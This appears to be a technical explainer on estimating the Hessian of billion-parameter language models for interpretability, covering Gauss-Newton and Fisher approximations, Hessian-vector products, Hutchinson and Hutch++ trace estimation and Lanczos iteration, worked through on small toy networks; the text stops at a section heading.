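# Estimating the Hessian of billion-parameter models for interpretability, and what the approximations discard

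## Curvature, circuits and why the full Hessian cannot be stored

A neural network is a function with many adjustable values, called parameters or weights. Training changes the weights to lower the loss, a number that measures how badly the network's outputs fit the data. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one). Its usual loss is the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token, averaged over a body of text. The gradient is the vector of first derivatives of the loss, one per parameter. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives, one for every pair of parameters. Its entry for parameters a and b is the rate at which the slope of the loss along a changes as b changes.

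*HessFormer* (Granziol, 2025) describes the Hessian as central to methods for estimating the influence of single training examples, pruning weights, rounding weights to fewer bits and speeding up training. Mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what algorithms a trained network carries out, is a more recent user. If changing two weights together changes the loss by more or less than the sum of their separate effects, the weights may belong to one computation. The Hessian has an entry for this interaction between every pair of weights.

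### The loss near the trained weights

Write θ for the vector of all parameters, δ for a small change to it, g for the gradient and H for the Hessian. The second-order expansion of the loss is

L(θ + δ) ≈ L(θ) + gᵀδ + ½ δᵀHδ

A network with two weights can show what the last term contributes. The first layer multiplies the input by w₁, and the second multiplies the result by w₂. If the input and the desired output are both 1 and the loss is half the squared error, then L = ½(w₁w₂ − 1)². At w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 2, the output is 2 and the loss is 0.5. The gradient is (2, 1), and the Hessian has rows (4, 3) and (3, 1).

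If both weights rise by 0.1, the slope adds 0.3 and the curvature term adds 0.055, which predicts a loss of 0.855 against a true 0.858. If w₁ rises by 0.1 and w₂ falls by 0.1, the slope adds 0.1 and the curvature term subtracts 0.005, which predicts 0.595 against a true 0.594. The diagonal entries 4 and 1 together contribute 0.025 to each move, so the difference in curvature between the moves comes entirely from the off-diagonal 3, the interaction between the layers.

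An eigenvector of the Hessian is a direction that the matrix only scales or reverses, and its eigenvalue is the curvature of the loss along that direction. The eigenvalues here are about 5.85 and −0.85, so the loss bends downward along the second eigenvector.

### Two sources of curvature

The loss depends on the weights in two stages: the weights determine the outputs, and the outputs determine the loss. Either stage can be curved, and the chain rule separates their contributions. In the notation of Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025), in *Better Hessians Matter*, slightly simplified, the Hessian over N examples is

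H = (1/N) Σᵢ JᵢᵀCᵢJᵢ + (1/N) Σᵢ Σₖ rᵢₖ ∇²uᵢₖ

Jᵢ holds the first derivatives of the network's outputs on example i with respect to the parameters. Cᵢ holds the second derivatives of the loss with respect to those outputs. rᵢₖ is the derivative of the loss with respect to output k, and ∇²uᵢₖ holds the second derivatives of that output with respect to the parameters.

The first sum is the generalized Gauss-Newton matrix (GGN), the part of the Hessian that remains when the network is treated as linear in its parameters. The second sum is the residual term. In the two-weight network, J is (2, 1) and C is 1, so the GGN has rows (4, 2) and (2, 1), with eigenvalues 5 and 0. The output error is 1, and the only nonzero second derivative of the output w₁w₂ is the mixed one, so the residual term has rows (0, 1) and (1, 0). The negative eigenvalue of the full Hessian therefore comes from the residual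 term. The GGN has no negative eigenvalues when the loss is convex in the outputs, as squared error and cross-entropy are.

The boundary between the network and the loss is a matter of convention. Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019), in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*, point out that the GGN depends on where this boundary is placed, and that an extreme choice makes it equal to the full Hessian. For language models, the boundary is usually at the logits, the raw scores that softmax turns into probabilities.

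Dropping the residual term loses nothing if the model fits every example perfectly, because every rᵢₖ is then zero. In the toy network, w₁ = w₂ = 1 gives the right answer, so the Hessian and the GGN coincide there. Kunstner and colleagues also bound the gap between the two matrices by a quantity that shrinks with these output errors. Hong and colleagues note that little is also lost in extremely wide networks that stay close to their starting weights during training, because their outputs are nearly linear in the parameters. For networks with piecewise-linear activation functions such as ReLU, they note that the residual term vanishes inside each layer but can remain between layers, as it does in the toy network.

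A language model does not fit its data perfectly, since most passages allow more than one next token and the output error on any single token stays well away from zero. The residual term can still be small if the model's probabilities match the true frequencies. The errors then average to zero over the possible continuations of each context, and with enough data the residual term averages to zero too. How closely a given model meets that condition has to be measured, and it will differ between text like its training data and text unlike it.

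### The Fisher matrix and its misnamed relative

The Fisher matrix, which comes from statistics, is the average of ggᵀ over inputs and sampled labels, where g is the gradient of a label's log-probability. The labels for each input are drawn from the model's own predicted distribution.

For softmax cross-entropy, this procedure gives exactly the GGN. Let p be the vector of predicted probabilities. When the label is y, the derivative of the loss with respect to the logits is p − e_y, where e_y has a 1 in position y and zeros elsewhere. Averaging the outer product of p − e_y with itself over labels drawn from p gives diag(p) − ppᵀ. C is the derivative of p − e_y with respect to the logits, and it also equals diag(p) − ppᵀ for every label because e_y is constant. *Fast Gauss-Newton for Multiclass Cross-Entropy* (2026) calls this matrix the softmax covariance. Both calculations place it between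 the same Jacobians, so both give JᵀCJ. *Low Rank Based Subspace Inference for the Laplace Approximation* (2025) gives the general condition that the second derivative of the loss with respect to the outputs must not depend on the label. Squared error also satisfies this condition.

Many programs use the correct next token from the data instead of a label drawn from the model. The result is called the "empirical Fisher", and it is a different matrix from the Fisher. Suppose there are only two tokens and the model gives the first a probability of 0.9. At the logits, both matrices are then multiples of the matrix with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The multiplier for the Fisher matrix is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. For the empirical Fisher, it is 0.01 when the first token is correct and 0.81 when the second is. If the first token is correct nine times in ten, these average to 0.09 and the two matrices agree.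 If the model has memorized the passage and the first token is always correct, the empirical Fisher is nine times too small, and at a probability of 0.99 it is 99 times too small.

Kunstner and colleagues conclude that the empirical Fisher is a poor measure of curvature for models flexible enough to fit their data almost perfectly. They also warn that statisticians use "empirical Fisher" for what machine-learning researchers call the Fisher. Convenience hardly justifies using the empirical Fisher instead of the Fisher, since drawing one label per input from the model takes no more compute than looking up the true one. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, draw their labels from the model for this reason, and so also need no labelled data.

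### Circuits

A circuit is a set of components, usually in several layers, that together compute an identifiable part of a model's behaviour. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the transformer, the architecture of nearly all large language models, as a set of layers connected by a shared channel called the residual stream (unrelated to the residual term). The stream holds one vector for each token position. Each layer reads from it through a linear map and adds its output back. Attention heads, which move information between positions, work in parallel within a layer.

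Take a text in which the name "Alice Moreau" occurs early on, and which has just reached "Alice" again. A good guess for the next token is "Moreau" (treating each name as one token), even if the model never met this person in training. Two heads can produce the guess, as *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) explains:

1. A previous-token head in an early layer copies into each position some information about the token before it. The position of "Moreau" now carries a trace of "Alice".
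2. An induction head in a later layer, working at the second "Alice", matches the current token against these traces. It attends to the position of "Moreau" and copies what it finds there, which raises the probability of "Moreau" as the next token.

One layer cannot do this because, as *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains, the first "Moreau" and the second "Alice" initially share no information, so an earlier layer has to link them. Consistent with this, Elhage and colleagues found induction heads only in models with at least two attention layers.

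The later head depends on the earlier one through composition, in which one component reads what an earlier component wrote, so the effect of each depends on the other. The induction head has nothing to match without the previous-token head, and the trace of "Alice" doesn't contribute to this prediction without the induction head. Elhage and colleagues describe this connection using "virtual weights", the product of the matrix one layer uses to write and the matrix a later layer uses to read. The toy network's w₁w₂ is the smallest possible example.

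Real circuits are more complicated than one head feeding another. In the small transformer studied in *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), any one of the three previous-token heads in the first layer was enough to bring at least one of the strongest induction heads in the second layer above chance. The earlier heads were partly redundant, so the effect of removing one depended on which others were still in place. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, reports that the mechanism behind the same behaviour is even more complex in larger models, which also contain layers of ordinary neurons.

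### Mechanisms as directions in parameter space

Most interpretability research starts from activations, the intermediate values a network computes on a given input, but some starts from the weights. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq et al., 2025) argues that a network's mechanisms do not generally line up with its neurons, heads or layers, and that parameter space is a natural place to look for them because training encodes them all in a single parameter vector. For example, many neurons across several layers may hold the knowledge that the sky is blue, but the paper argues that a single direction in parameter space implements it. Moving the weights along this direction would change the output on inputs that call for the fact, while removing the weights' component along it would leave the output on other inputs unchanged.

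Braun and colleagues search for such directions by training a set of candidates. Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024) use curvature instead. In *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, they expand the loss around a minimum, where the gradient is zero and the Hessian gives the leading-order change in loss. If moving the parameters in some direction leaves the loss unchanged, that direction is an eigenvector of the Hessian with eigenvalue zero, and the model does not use it on that data.

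At w₁ = w₂ = 1 the toy network has one such direction. Raising both weights by 0.1 increases the loss from zero to 0.022, but raising one and lowering the other by 0.1 increases it only to 0.00005, because their product barely changes. The same happens on a larger scale in attention heads, where two of a head's matrices affect the output only through their product. Such directions make the raw weights a misleading guide to what the network computes, and Bushnaq and colleagues want to remove them from the analysis.

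Whether a direction looks flat depends on the data used to measure the loss. A direction used only for French grammar will look flat on an English corpus. Two different functions can also have the same average training loss, so Bushnaq and colleagues propose a "behavioral loss", the mean squared difference between the outputs of the altered network and those of the original. At the original weights the outputs match exactly, so the residual term is zero and the Hessian of this loss equals its GGN.

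Merullo and colleagues, who work at the interpretability company Goodfire, propose that directions of high average curvature belong to mechanisms that many inputs share. This is compatible with older findings that memorized examples had the sharpest curvature, because averaging shrinks curvature that appears on only a few examples. Suppose one direction has a curvature of 100 on one example in ten thousand and none elsewhere, while another has a curvature of 1 on every example. Their averages are 0.01 and 1. Merullo and colleagues write that the idiosyncratic directions "largely cancel", but "are diluted" would be more exact, since the Fisher matrix has no negative eigenvalues. The argument makes high-curvature directions good candidates for shared mechanisms, but it doesn't show that each eigenvector is one mechanism. Ranking directions by average curvature will also put those that matter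 a great deal to a few rare inputs near the bottom.

### Four exabytes

Identifying a model's mechanisms from the eigenvectors of its Hessian is difficult because the full matrix is too large to store. For a model with one billion parameters, which is small by current standards, the Hessian has 10⁹ × 10⁹ = 10¹⁸ entries. At four bytes per 32-bit entry, it takes up 4 exabytes, while the weights take up 4 gigabytes. The matrix is symmetric, so storing half of it is enough, but those 2 exabytes would still fill 25 million accelerators with 80 gigabytes of memory each. The size grows with the square of the parameter count, so the full matrix for a seven-billion-parameter model takes up 196 exabytes. Inverting a dense matrix or finding all its eigenvectors also takes a number of operations that grows with the cube of its side, which is roughly 10²⁷ for the one-billion-parameter model.

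Researchers can avoid storing the full Hessian in two ways. The first is to multiply the true Hessian by chosen vectors without forming the matrix. This doesn't give its individual entries, but with enough products researchers can estimate summary properties such as the sum of its eigenvalues or their rough distribution. Granziol notes that even one product is difficult for a model of 10 to 100 billion parameters, because it needs more memory than a single GPU has. Granziol and Juarev (2026) have since spread the work over many GPUs and applied it to a model of 120 billion parameters in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*.

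The second way replaces the Hessian with an approximation small enough to store. It usually starts from the GGN and divides the parameters into groups, one for each weight matrix or each layer. A block is the part of a curvature matrix that pairs a group with itself or with another group. If each layer is a group, the toy Hessian has diagonal blocks 4 and 1 and cross-layer block 3. A block-diagonal approximation keeps the blocks that pair a group with itself and sets the rest to zero. Kronecker-factored curvature (K-FAC), which Merullo and colleagues use, then compresses each remaining block into two much smaller matrices.

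Granziol and Juarev object that setting every cross-layer block of the Hessian to zero discards strong coupling between layers. This objection is more serious for interpretability than for most other uses, because a circuit such as the induction circuit spans layers and works by composition. If the interactions between layers are what make its parts a circuit, the approximation may remove the structure that researchers are trying to find.

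## Hessian-vector products and Hutchinson's trace estimate

A Hessian-vector product (HVP) is the Hessian H multiplied by a vector v that has one entry per parameter. The result, Hv, gives the rate at which each entry of the gradient changes as the weights move along v. Hv is the same size as the gradient, so it avoids the storage problem of the full matrix.

The two-weight network at w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 2 has a Hessian with rows (4, 3) and (3, 1). Multiplying it by v = (1, 1) gives (7, 4). The 7 is the sum of the first weight's own curvature, 4, and its interaction with the second layer, 3, but the two can't be separated from this product alone. Multiplying by v = (1, 0) gives the first column, (4, 3), which shows each value separately. Recovering the whole Hessian this way takes one product per parameter, and a billion products at one second each would take 32 years. HVPs are therefore useful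 when a few well-chosen vectors are enough to answer a question about the matrix.

### The exact product

An exact HVP takes about as much computation as a gradient, as Pearlmutter (1993) showed in *Fast Exact Multiplication by the Hessian*. Libraries such as PyTorch can compute it in three steps:

1. Compute the gradient g and keep a record of the operations that produced it.
2. Take the dot product gᵀv, which is a single number.
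3. Differentiate this number with respect to the weights, treating v as a constant.

The derivative of gᵀv with respect to weight i is the sum of Hᵢⱼvⱼ over all j, which is entry i of Hv. In the toy network the gradient is ((w₁w₂ − 1)w₂, (w₁w₂ − 1)w₁), so for v = (1, 1) the dot product is (w₁w₂ − 1)(w₁ + w₂). Its derivative is w₂(w₁ + w₂) + (w₁w₂ − 1) = 7 with respect to w₁ and w₁(w₁ + w₂) + (w₁w₂ − 1) = 4 with respect to w₂.

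Pearlmutter credits this form to Werbos, who published it in 1988. His own derivation follows the gradient calculation in its usual order and, alongside each intermediate quantity, computes how fast that quantity changes as the weights move along v. In the toy network, the hidden value w₁ changes at rate 1 and the output w₁w₂ at rate 3. Carrying these rates back through the network gives (7, 4) again. Both versions are exact apart from rounding error.

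The difficulty is memory, because the program has to keep the record of the whole gradient computation to differentiate it again, as Ilin (2025) notes in *Hessian of Perplexity for Large Language Models by PyTorch autograd (Open Source)*. Granziol puts the memory requirement for a 70-billion-parameter transformer at twice the memory for activations, plus an extra buffer the size of the gradient.

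### The difference of two gradients

A cheaper route in memory is to compute the gradient at two nearby points and see how much it has changed:

Hv ≈ [g(θ + εv) − g(θ − εv)] / 2ε

Here ε is a small step. In the toy network with v = (1, 1) and ε = 0.1, the gradient is (2.751, 1.441) after a step forward along v and (1.349, 0.639) after a step back, so the two-sided estimate is (7.01, 4.01). Stepping only forward and comparing with the gradient at the original weights gives (7.51, 4.41). The two-sided estimate is much more accurate because the terms of even order in ε are the same on both sides and cancel.

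The step can be too long or too short. If it is long, the curvature itself changes along the way. This truncation error grows as ε². If the step is short, the two gradients are nearly equal, and subtracting them leaves mostly rounding error, which the division by 2ε then magnifies. Granziol and Juarev bound the total error, for a v of length 1, by approximately

(ε²/6)·T + (u/ε)·G

where u is the relative precision of the number format, G is the length of the gradient, and T is the length of the gradient's third derivative along v. The sum is smallest when ε is about (uG/T)^(1/3), and the error is then proportional to u^(2/3). For 32-bit numbers (float32), u is about 10⁻⁷, and Granziol and Juarev give a best step of 10⁻³ to 10⁻² and a typical error of about 10⁻⁵. For bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in training, u is about 0.004, the best step is about 0.1 and the typical error about 10⁻².

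These figures are rough, because they follow from the formula only if G and T are both close to 1. They are also absolute errors, so they can be large relative to Hv when Hv is short. For a random unit vector v, the mean squared length of Hv is the sum of the Hessian's squared entries divided by the number of parameters. When a few directions hold most of the curvature, an error of 10⁻² may therefore be as large as Hv itself.

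The bound also omits the error from rounding θ + εv, which Pearlmutter pointed out in 1993. A random vector of length 1 in a billion dimensions has entries of about 0.00003, so a step of 0.1 moves each weight by about 0.000003. A bfloat16 weight near 0.02 would round back to its original value, because bfloat16 numbers in that range are about 0.0001 apart. If most weights did so, the difference between the two gradients would not measure curvature. Float32 numbers near 0.02 are about 0.000000002 apart, which is close enough even for a step of 0.001.

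### Models split across many GPUs

The exact method doesn't work under fully sharded data parallelism (FSDP), the usual way of dividing a large model across GPUs. Each GPU permanently stores only a piece, or shard, of every layer's weights, gathers the other pieces just before it needs them, and discards the copies afterwards. During the backward pass, the GPUs add up their gradients, and each keeps the part that matches its own shard. Granziol explains that FSDP adds up the gradients outside the record of operations and then clears them, so a second differentiation cannot trace how they were computed.

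Granziol's software, HessFormer, avoids FSDP by putting whole layers on different GPUs. This preserves the record, so the exact three-step method works. Each GPU computes its own layers' share of gᵀv, and one GPU adds the shares together. As a check, Granziol trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model both on one GPU and split over four, and the losses differed by about one part in a million. HessFormer made HVPs possible for a 70-billion-parameter model on a single eight-GPU machine, but the layers have to run one after another, so only one GPU works at a time.

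Granziol and Juarev return to FSDP and replace the second differentiation with a difference of two gradients:

1. Each GPU adds ε times its piece of v to its own piece of the weights.
2. The GPUs compute the gradient over the data exactly as they would in training.
3. Each GPU subtracts 2ε times its piece of v, and together they compute the gradient again.
4. Each GPU restores its weights and divides the difference between its two gradient pieces by 2ε.

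No GPU needs all of v, all of Hv or any weights beyond those that FSDP already gathers. Each product takes two gradient computations and a small amount of vector arithmetic. The products have the truncation and rounding errors of any finite difference, so they are exact, as Granziol and Juarev call them, only in the sense that the method assumes no structure in the Hessian.

| Method | Model | GPUs | Batch size | Seconds per product |
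|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shard-local | Qwen 0.6B | 1 | 160 | 12.40 |
| Shard-local | Qwen 0.6B | 8 | 160 | 2.16 |
| Shard-local | Qwen 32B | 8 | 64 | 9.36 |
| Shard-local | Qwen 32B | 16 | 72 | 5.20 |
| Shard-local | Qwen 32B | 8 | 80 | 22.21 |
| HessFormer | Qwen 32B | 8 | 32 | 89.57 |

Eight GPUs ran the small model 5.7 times as fast as one, and 16 GPUs ran the 32-billion-parameter model 1.8 times as fast as 8, with a slightly larger batch. Some loss of efficiency is normal because sharding a model that would fit on one GPU adds communication. Granziol and Juarev estimate that this can lengthen a 100-millisecond step to 135 milliseconds.

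The comparison with HessFormer is harder to interpret. Granziol and Juarev report a fourfold speedup, but their shard-local method processed 80 sequences at a time and HessFormer only 32. The gain per sequence is about tenfold if each timing covers one batch, or fourfold if both timings cover the same amount of text. The shard-local method also took more than twice as long here as in the scaling test on the same number of GPUs, although the batch was only a quarter larger, so the two tests must have differed in some other way. There is little doubt that the shard-local method is faster, since HessFormer leaves most of its GPUs idle by design.

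An HVP also depends on the text used for the gradients, because it is an average over that text. Ilin computed a 25 × 25 piece of the Hessian of OPT-125M, a small language model, and found that about 60 of the 140 sequences in a standard validation set gave a result close to that from all 140. A piece this small is weak evidence about the rest of the matrix.

### Hutchinson's estimator

The trace of a matrix is the sum of its diagonal entries and also of its eigenvalues. For a Hessian, the trace divided by the number of parameters is the average curvature over random directions. Hutchinson's method estimates the trace from Hessian-vector products alone, without computing any diagonal entry.

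Let the entries of a probe vector v be independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. Written out in full,

vᵀHv = Σᵢ Σⱼ Hᵢⱼvᵢvⱼ

The average of vᵢvⱼ is 1 when i = j and 0 otherwise, so the off-diagonal terms vanish on average and E[vᵀHv] = Σᵢ Hᵢᵢ = tr(H). In practice, one draws m probes and averages vᵀHv over them. Meyer, Musco and colleagues (2020), in *Hutch++*, trace the idea to Girard, who used Gaussian entries in 1987, and to Hutchinson, who suggested entries of +1 or −1 with equal probability, known as a Rademacher vector.

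In the toy network, a Rademacher probe v is (1, 1), (1, −1) or the negative of one of these. For (1, 1), Hv = (7, 4), so vᵀHv = 7 + 4 = 11. For (1, −1), Hv = (1, 2), so vᵀHv = 1 − 2 = −1. Negating v leaves vᵀHv unchanged, so 11 and −1 are equally likely. Their mean is 5, which is the trace, but each single-probe estimate is off by 6.

The variance is easy to work out. With random signs, vᵢ² is always exactly 1, so the diagonal contributes the full trace every time and all the error comes from off the diagonal. Each pair of weights i and j adds 2Hᵢⱼvᵢvⱼ, which has variance 4Hᵢⱼ², and the contributions of different pairs are uncorrelated. Let ‖H‖² be the sum of the squares of all the entries; its square root is the Frobenius norm. The variance of one probe's estimate is then

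- 2(‖H‖² − Σᵢ Hᵢᵢ²) for Rademacher probes
- 2‖H‖² for Gaussian probes, because vᵢ² now has variance 2 and the diagonal adds its own noise

For the toy Hessian, ‖H‖² is 35 and the squared diagonal entries sum to 17, so the variance is 36 with a Rademacher probe and 70 with a Gaussian one. Averaging over m probes divides both variances by m, so a hundred Rademacher probes would estimate the trace of 5 with a standard deviation of 0.6. Martinsson and Tropp (2020), in *Randomized Numerical Linear Algebra*, note that Rademacher probes have the lowest variance of any probes whose entries are independent with mean 0 and variance 1.

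How many probes a large model needs depends on how its curvature is distributed. If a matrix has k equal positive eigenvalues and the rest are zero, one Gaussian probe has a relative error of about √(2/k), which is 4% for a thousand eigenvalues and 141% for a single one. A guarantee for every matrix without negative eigenvalues must also cover matrices with only a few large eigenvalues. *Randomized Matrix-free Trace and Log-Determinant Estimators* (2016) reports a bound of this kind, under which about 2,200 Rademacher probes are enough to be within 10% of the trace with 95% probability. At 22 seconds per Hessian-vector product, that would take over 13 hours. Far fewer probes are usually enough, and the scatter of the individual estimates shows how large the error is, so there is little reason to publish a trace without an error estimate.

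The full Hessian has negative eigenvalues, and for such matrices it is impossible to guarantee a small error relative to the trace. For example, the residual term of the toy network, with rows (0, 1) and (1, 0), has trace 0, but every Rademacher probe gives 2 or −2. Martinsson and Tropp warn that in such cases the variance may no longer be comparable with the trace.

### Hutch++

Most of the error comes from large eigenvalues, because the variance depends on their squares. Meyer and colleagues therefore find the directions with the largest eigenvalues first and deal with them exactly. Their algorithm, Hutch++, divides a budget of m products into three equal parts:

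1. Multiply the matrix by m/3 random sign vectors. Multiplication stretches each vector most along the directions with large eigenvalues, so the results lean towards those directions. Compute a set of perpendicular unit vectors, Q, that spans them.
2. Multiply the matrix by the vectors in Q, which gives the trace within this subspace exactly.
3. Estimate the rest of the trace with Hutchinson's method, using probes with their component in the subspace removed.

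The GGN of the toy network, with rows (4, 2) and (2, 1), is an extreme case because it has only one nonzero eigenvalue. Hutchinson's estimator with random signs gives 9 or 1, averaging 5. In Hutch++, multiplying the matrix by (1, 1) gives (6, 3), which points along the eigenvector with the nonzero eigenvalue. The trace within that direction is 5 and the remainder is zero, so the estimate is exact.

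For a matrix without negative eigenvalues, Hutch++ reaches a relative error of ε with a number of matrix-vector products proportional to 1/ε, whereas Hutchinson's estimator needs a number proportional to 1/ε². Reducing the error tenfold therefore takes ten times as many products with Hutch++, compared with a hundred times as many with Hutchinson's estimator. Meyer and colleagues prove that no method based on matrix-vector products can do much better than Hutch++.

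This guarantee covers the GGN and the Fisher matrix but not the full Hessian. For matrices with negative eigenvalues, the generalized guarantees depend on the sum of the eigenvalues' absolute values, which may be far larger than the trace. In Meyer and colleagues' experiments, Hutch++ still beat Hutchinson's estimator on such matrices. For language models, storing Q is a bigger obstacle. With a budget of 30 products, Q holds ten vectors as long as the parameter vector. For a 32-billion-parameter model in float32, these take up 1.3 terabytes, twice the memory of eight 80-gigabyte GPUs. Hutchinson's estimator avoids this storage because each probe can be discarded after use. Hutch++ is practical for smaller models, and the library *hessian-eigenthings* offers it for models loaded through TransformerLens, a common interpretability toolkit.

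### Estimating the diagonal

The same products can estimate each diagonal entry separately. Instead of adding up the terms of vᵀHv, one multiplies v and Hv entry by entry. For random signs, entry i of the result is

vᵢ(Hv)ᵢ = Hᵢᵢ + Σ_{j≠i} Hᵢⱼvᵢvⱼ

and the second part averages to zero. The two kinds of probe in the toy network give (7, 4) and (1, −2), whose mean is (4, 1), the true diagonal. The entries of each estimate add up to Hutchinson's estimate of the trace, here 11 and −1.

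The diagonal is harder to estimate than the trace. *Randomized algorithms in numerical linear algebra for scientific computing* (Epperly, Kressner and Nakatsukasa, 2026) gives the expected squared error of the whole diagonal as the sum of the squared off-diagonal entries divided by m, the number of probes. Each weight's estimate includes noise from its interactions with every other weight. In a billion-parameter model, if each interaction were only 0.003% as large as the weight's own curvature, the noise from one probe would be as large as that curvature.

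Based on pieces of the Hessian that each cover at most 1,800 weights, Ilin reports that the Hessian of OPT-125M is approximately diagonal. Pearlmutter had expected the diagonal to become less dominant as networks grew. Both can be right, because individually negligible off-diagonal entries can together outweigh the diagonal when there are enough of them.

*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (Ataee and Triantafillou, 2026) uses Hessian estimates to evaluate methods that try to remove chosen knowledge, for example about biological weapons, from a trained language model. TRIAGE estimates the diagonal of the Hessian before and after unlearning and reports the relative change on three kinds of text: the material to forget, related material that the model should keep, and general text. The estimates use Rademacher probes and differences of gradients, with four probes per batch for models of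 3 to 8 billion parameters. For a 32-billion-parameter model, Ataee and Triantafillou had to use only one probe per batch and compress the weights to 4 bits. They sort unlearning methods into classes with a separate measure, the diagonal of the empirical Fisher, and use the Hessian as supporting evidence.

The results show how noisy such an estimate can be. The unlearning method ATU left Llama-3.1-8B almost unchanged. The Fisher measure moved by 0.03% on the text to forget, and the model predicted the text to forget, related text and general text as well as before. Yet the estimated Hessian diagonal changed by 22%, 23% and 27% on these three kinds of text, respectively. For RMU, a method that did alter the model, the changes were 52%, 44% and 27%. RMU therefore changed the estimate on general text no more than ATU did, and only the amount by which its changes exceed ATU's is informative.

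Ataee and Triantafillou also varied the number of probes. For a third method, NPO, the change stayed between 61% and 62% with two, four and eight probes per batch, which they take as a sign that four are enough. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the ratio of the change to the original diagonal would also be stable if noise dominated both. More probes reduce the noise in each by the same factor.

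TRIAGE uses a step size of ε = 10⁻³, which looks like the value that Granziol and Juarev recommend for float32. But their formula is for a vector of length 1, and a vector of 8 billion random signs has a length of about 90,000, so TRIAGE moves the weights a distance of about 90. The difference of the two gradients, divided by 2ε, equals the average of Hv over the segment between the two points. The result therefore describes curvature in a wide region around the trained weights, not at the weights. This may do no harm if the curvature changes slowly along random directions, but the sensitivity tests do not vary ε.

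### Interactions missing from the trace and the diagonal

Hutchinson's estimator makes no assumptions about the network's architecture, such as independence between layers, and with enough probes it converges to the trace of the true Hessian. Its limitation for interpretability is that the trace excludes interactions between layers, because every entry of a cross-layer block lies off the diagonal. In the toy network, the two weights have curvatures 4 and 1 and interact with a strength of 3, but two weights with the same curvatures and no interaction would have the same diagonal and trace. Similarly, if a previous-token head and an induction head work together, neither the diagonal nor the trace includes the interaction between their weights.

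Computing the trace layer by layer doesn't help. Summing the diagonal estimates for a layer's weights gives the trace of that layer's own block, and the cross-layer entries contribute only noise to the estimate.

Positive and negative curvature also cancel in the trace. The toy Hessian's eigenvalues of 5.85 and −0.85 add up to 5, but so would 100 and −95. The trace can therefore be small even when the loss curves sharply upward in some directions and downward in others. In ReLU networks, the residual term is zero within each layer, so it adds nothing to the trace. The Hessian and the GGN then have the same trace, however much their cross-layer entries differ. Language models mostly use smoother activation functions, so their two traces may not be exactly equal.

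Hessian-vector products can be used to estimate more than the trace. In the toy network, half the variance of the Rademacher estimates is 18, the sum of the squares of the two off-diagonal 3s. The probes give Hv = (7, 4) and (1, 2), and the mean of their squared lengths, 65 and 5, is 35, which is the squared Frobenius norm ‖H‖². Epperly and colleagues show that two Gaussian probes are enough to estimate the Frobenius norm of any matrix to within a factor of ten with 99% probability. A researcher who has estimated the trace can therefore estimate the total strength of the interactions with almost no extra computation.

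That total mixes within-layer and cross-layer interactions. Separating them requires a probe that is zero outside one layer, such as v = (1, 0) in the toy network. The product's entries for the other layers, here the 3 in (4, 3), then come only from cross-layer blocks. Granziol and Juarev use such masked probes to test the block-diagonal approximation.

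## Lanczos iteration and the spectrum of the full Hessian

Hutchinson's method multiplies the Hessian H by independent random vectors, whereas Lanczos iteration starts from one random vector and builds each new vector from the previous product. Lanczos iteration estimates the largest and smallest eigenvalues of H and their eigenvectors. With a little extra work, it also estimates the spectrum, the distribution of all the eigenvalues.

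As in Hutch++, multiplication by H turns almost any starting vector towards the eigenvectors whose eigenvalues are largest in size. Lanczos iteration keeps the information from every product along the way:

1. Draw a random vector and scale it to length 1. This is q₁.
2. Compute Hqⱼ and the number αⱼ = qⱼᵀHqⱼ, which is the curvature along qⱼ.
3. Subtract from Hqⱼ its components along qⱼ and qⱼ₋₁. The length of what remains is βⱼ, and dividing by βⱼ gives the next vector, qⱼ₊₁.
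4. After m rounds, write the α's on the diagonal of an m × m matrix T and the β's on either side of the diagonal. The eigenvalues of T, known as Ritz values, are the estimates.

Steps 2 and 3 amount to the three-term recurrence

βⱼqⱼ₊₁ = Hqⱼ − αⱼqⱼ − βⱼ₋₁qⱼ₋₁

Two subtractions are enough to make the new vector perpendicular to all the earlier ones, because H is symmetric. The overlap of Hqⱼ with an earlier qᵢ therefore equals the overlap of Hqᵢ with qⱼ. Since Hqᵢ is a combination of the first i + 1 vectors, this overlap is zero whenever i < j − 1, so only the components of Hqⱼ along qⱼ and qⱼ₋₁ need to be subtracted.

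### Two steps on a three-weight network

Suppose the toy network has a third layer, so it computes w₁w₂w₃, and the weights are (1, 1, 2). The output is still 2 and the error is still 1. The Hessian has rows (4, 6, 3), (6, 4, 3) and (3, 3, 1), and its eigenvalues are 11.685, −0.685 and −2.

We use q₁ = (1, 0, 0) instead of a random vector to keep the arithmetic simple. Then Hq₁ = (4, 6, 3) and α₁ = 4. Removing the component along q₁ leaves (0, 6, 3), which has length β₁ = 6.708, so q₂ = (0, 0.894, 0.447).

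The second product is Hq₂ = (6.708, 4.919, 3.130), which gives α₂ = 5.8. Removing the components along q₂ and q₁ leaves (0, −0.268, 0.537), whose length is β₂ = 0.6.

T now has rows (4, 6.708) and (6.708, 5.8), and its eigenvalues are 11.668 and −1.868. Two matrix-vector products have given estimates of the largest eigenvalue to within 0.2% and the smallest to within 7%, but no estimate of the middle one. Each eigenvalue of T, called a Ritz value, lies within β₂, the norm of the last remainder, of some true eigenvalue. A third step would give all three eigenvalues exactly.

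The eigenvectors of T give the weights for combining q₁ and q₂ into estimates of the eigenvectors of H. For the largest eigenvalue, the estimate is (0.66, 0.67, 0.34) and the true eigenvector is (0.66, 0.66, 0.37), which has large entries in all three layers. A block-diagonal approximation would have removed the interactions between layers, so every eigenvector would lie in a single layer.

Lanczos iteration requires only that the matrix is symmetric and stays the same from one product to the next, so every product must use the same text. How fast it converges to the largest eigenvalue depends on the gap between that eigenvalue and the next one, relative to the spread of the rest. If the gap is a hundred times smaller, convergence takes roughly ten times as many steps. Isolated eigenvalues at either end of the spectrum therefore appear after a few steps, while crowded ones may take hundreds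 or thousands.

### Duplicate eigenvalues

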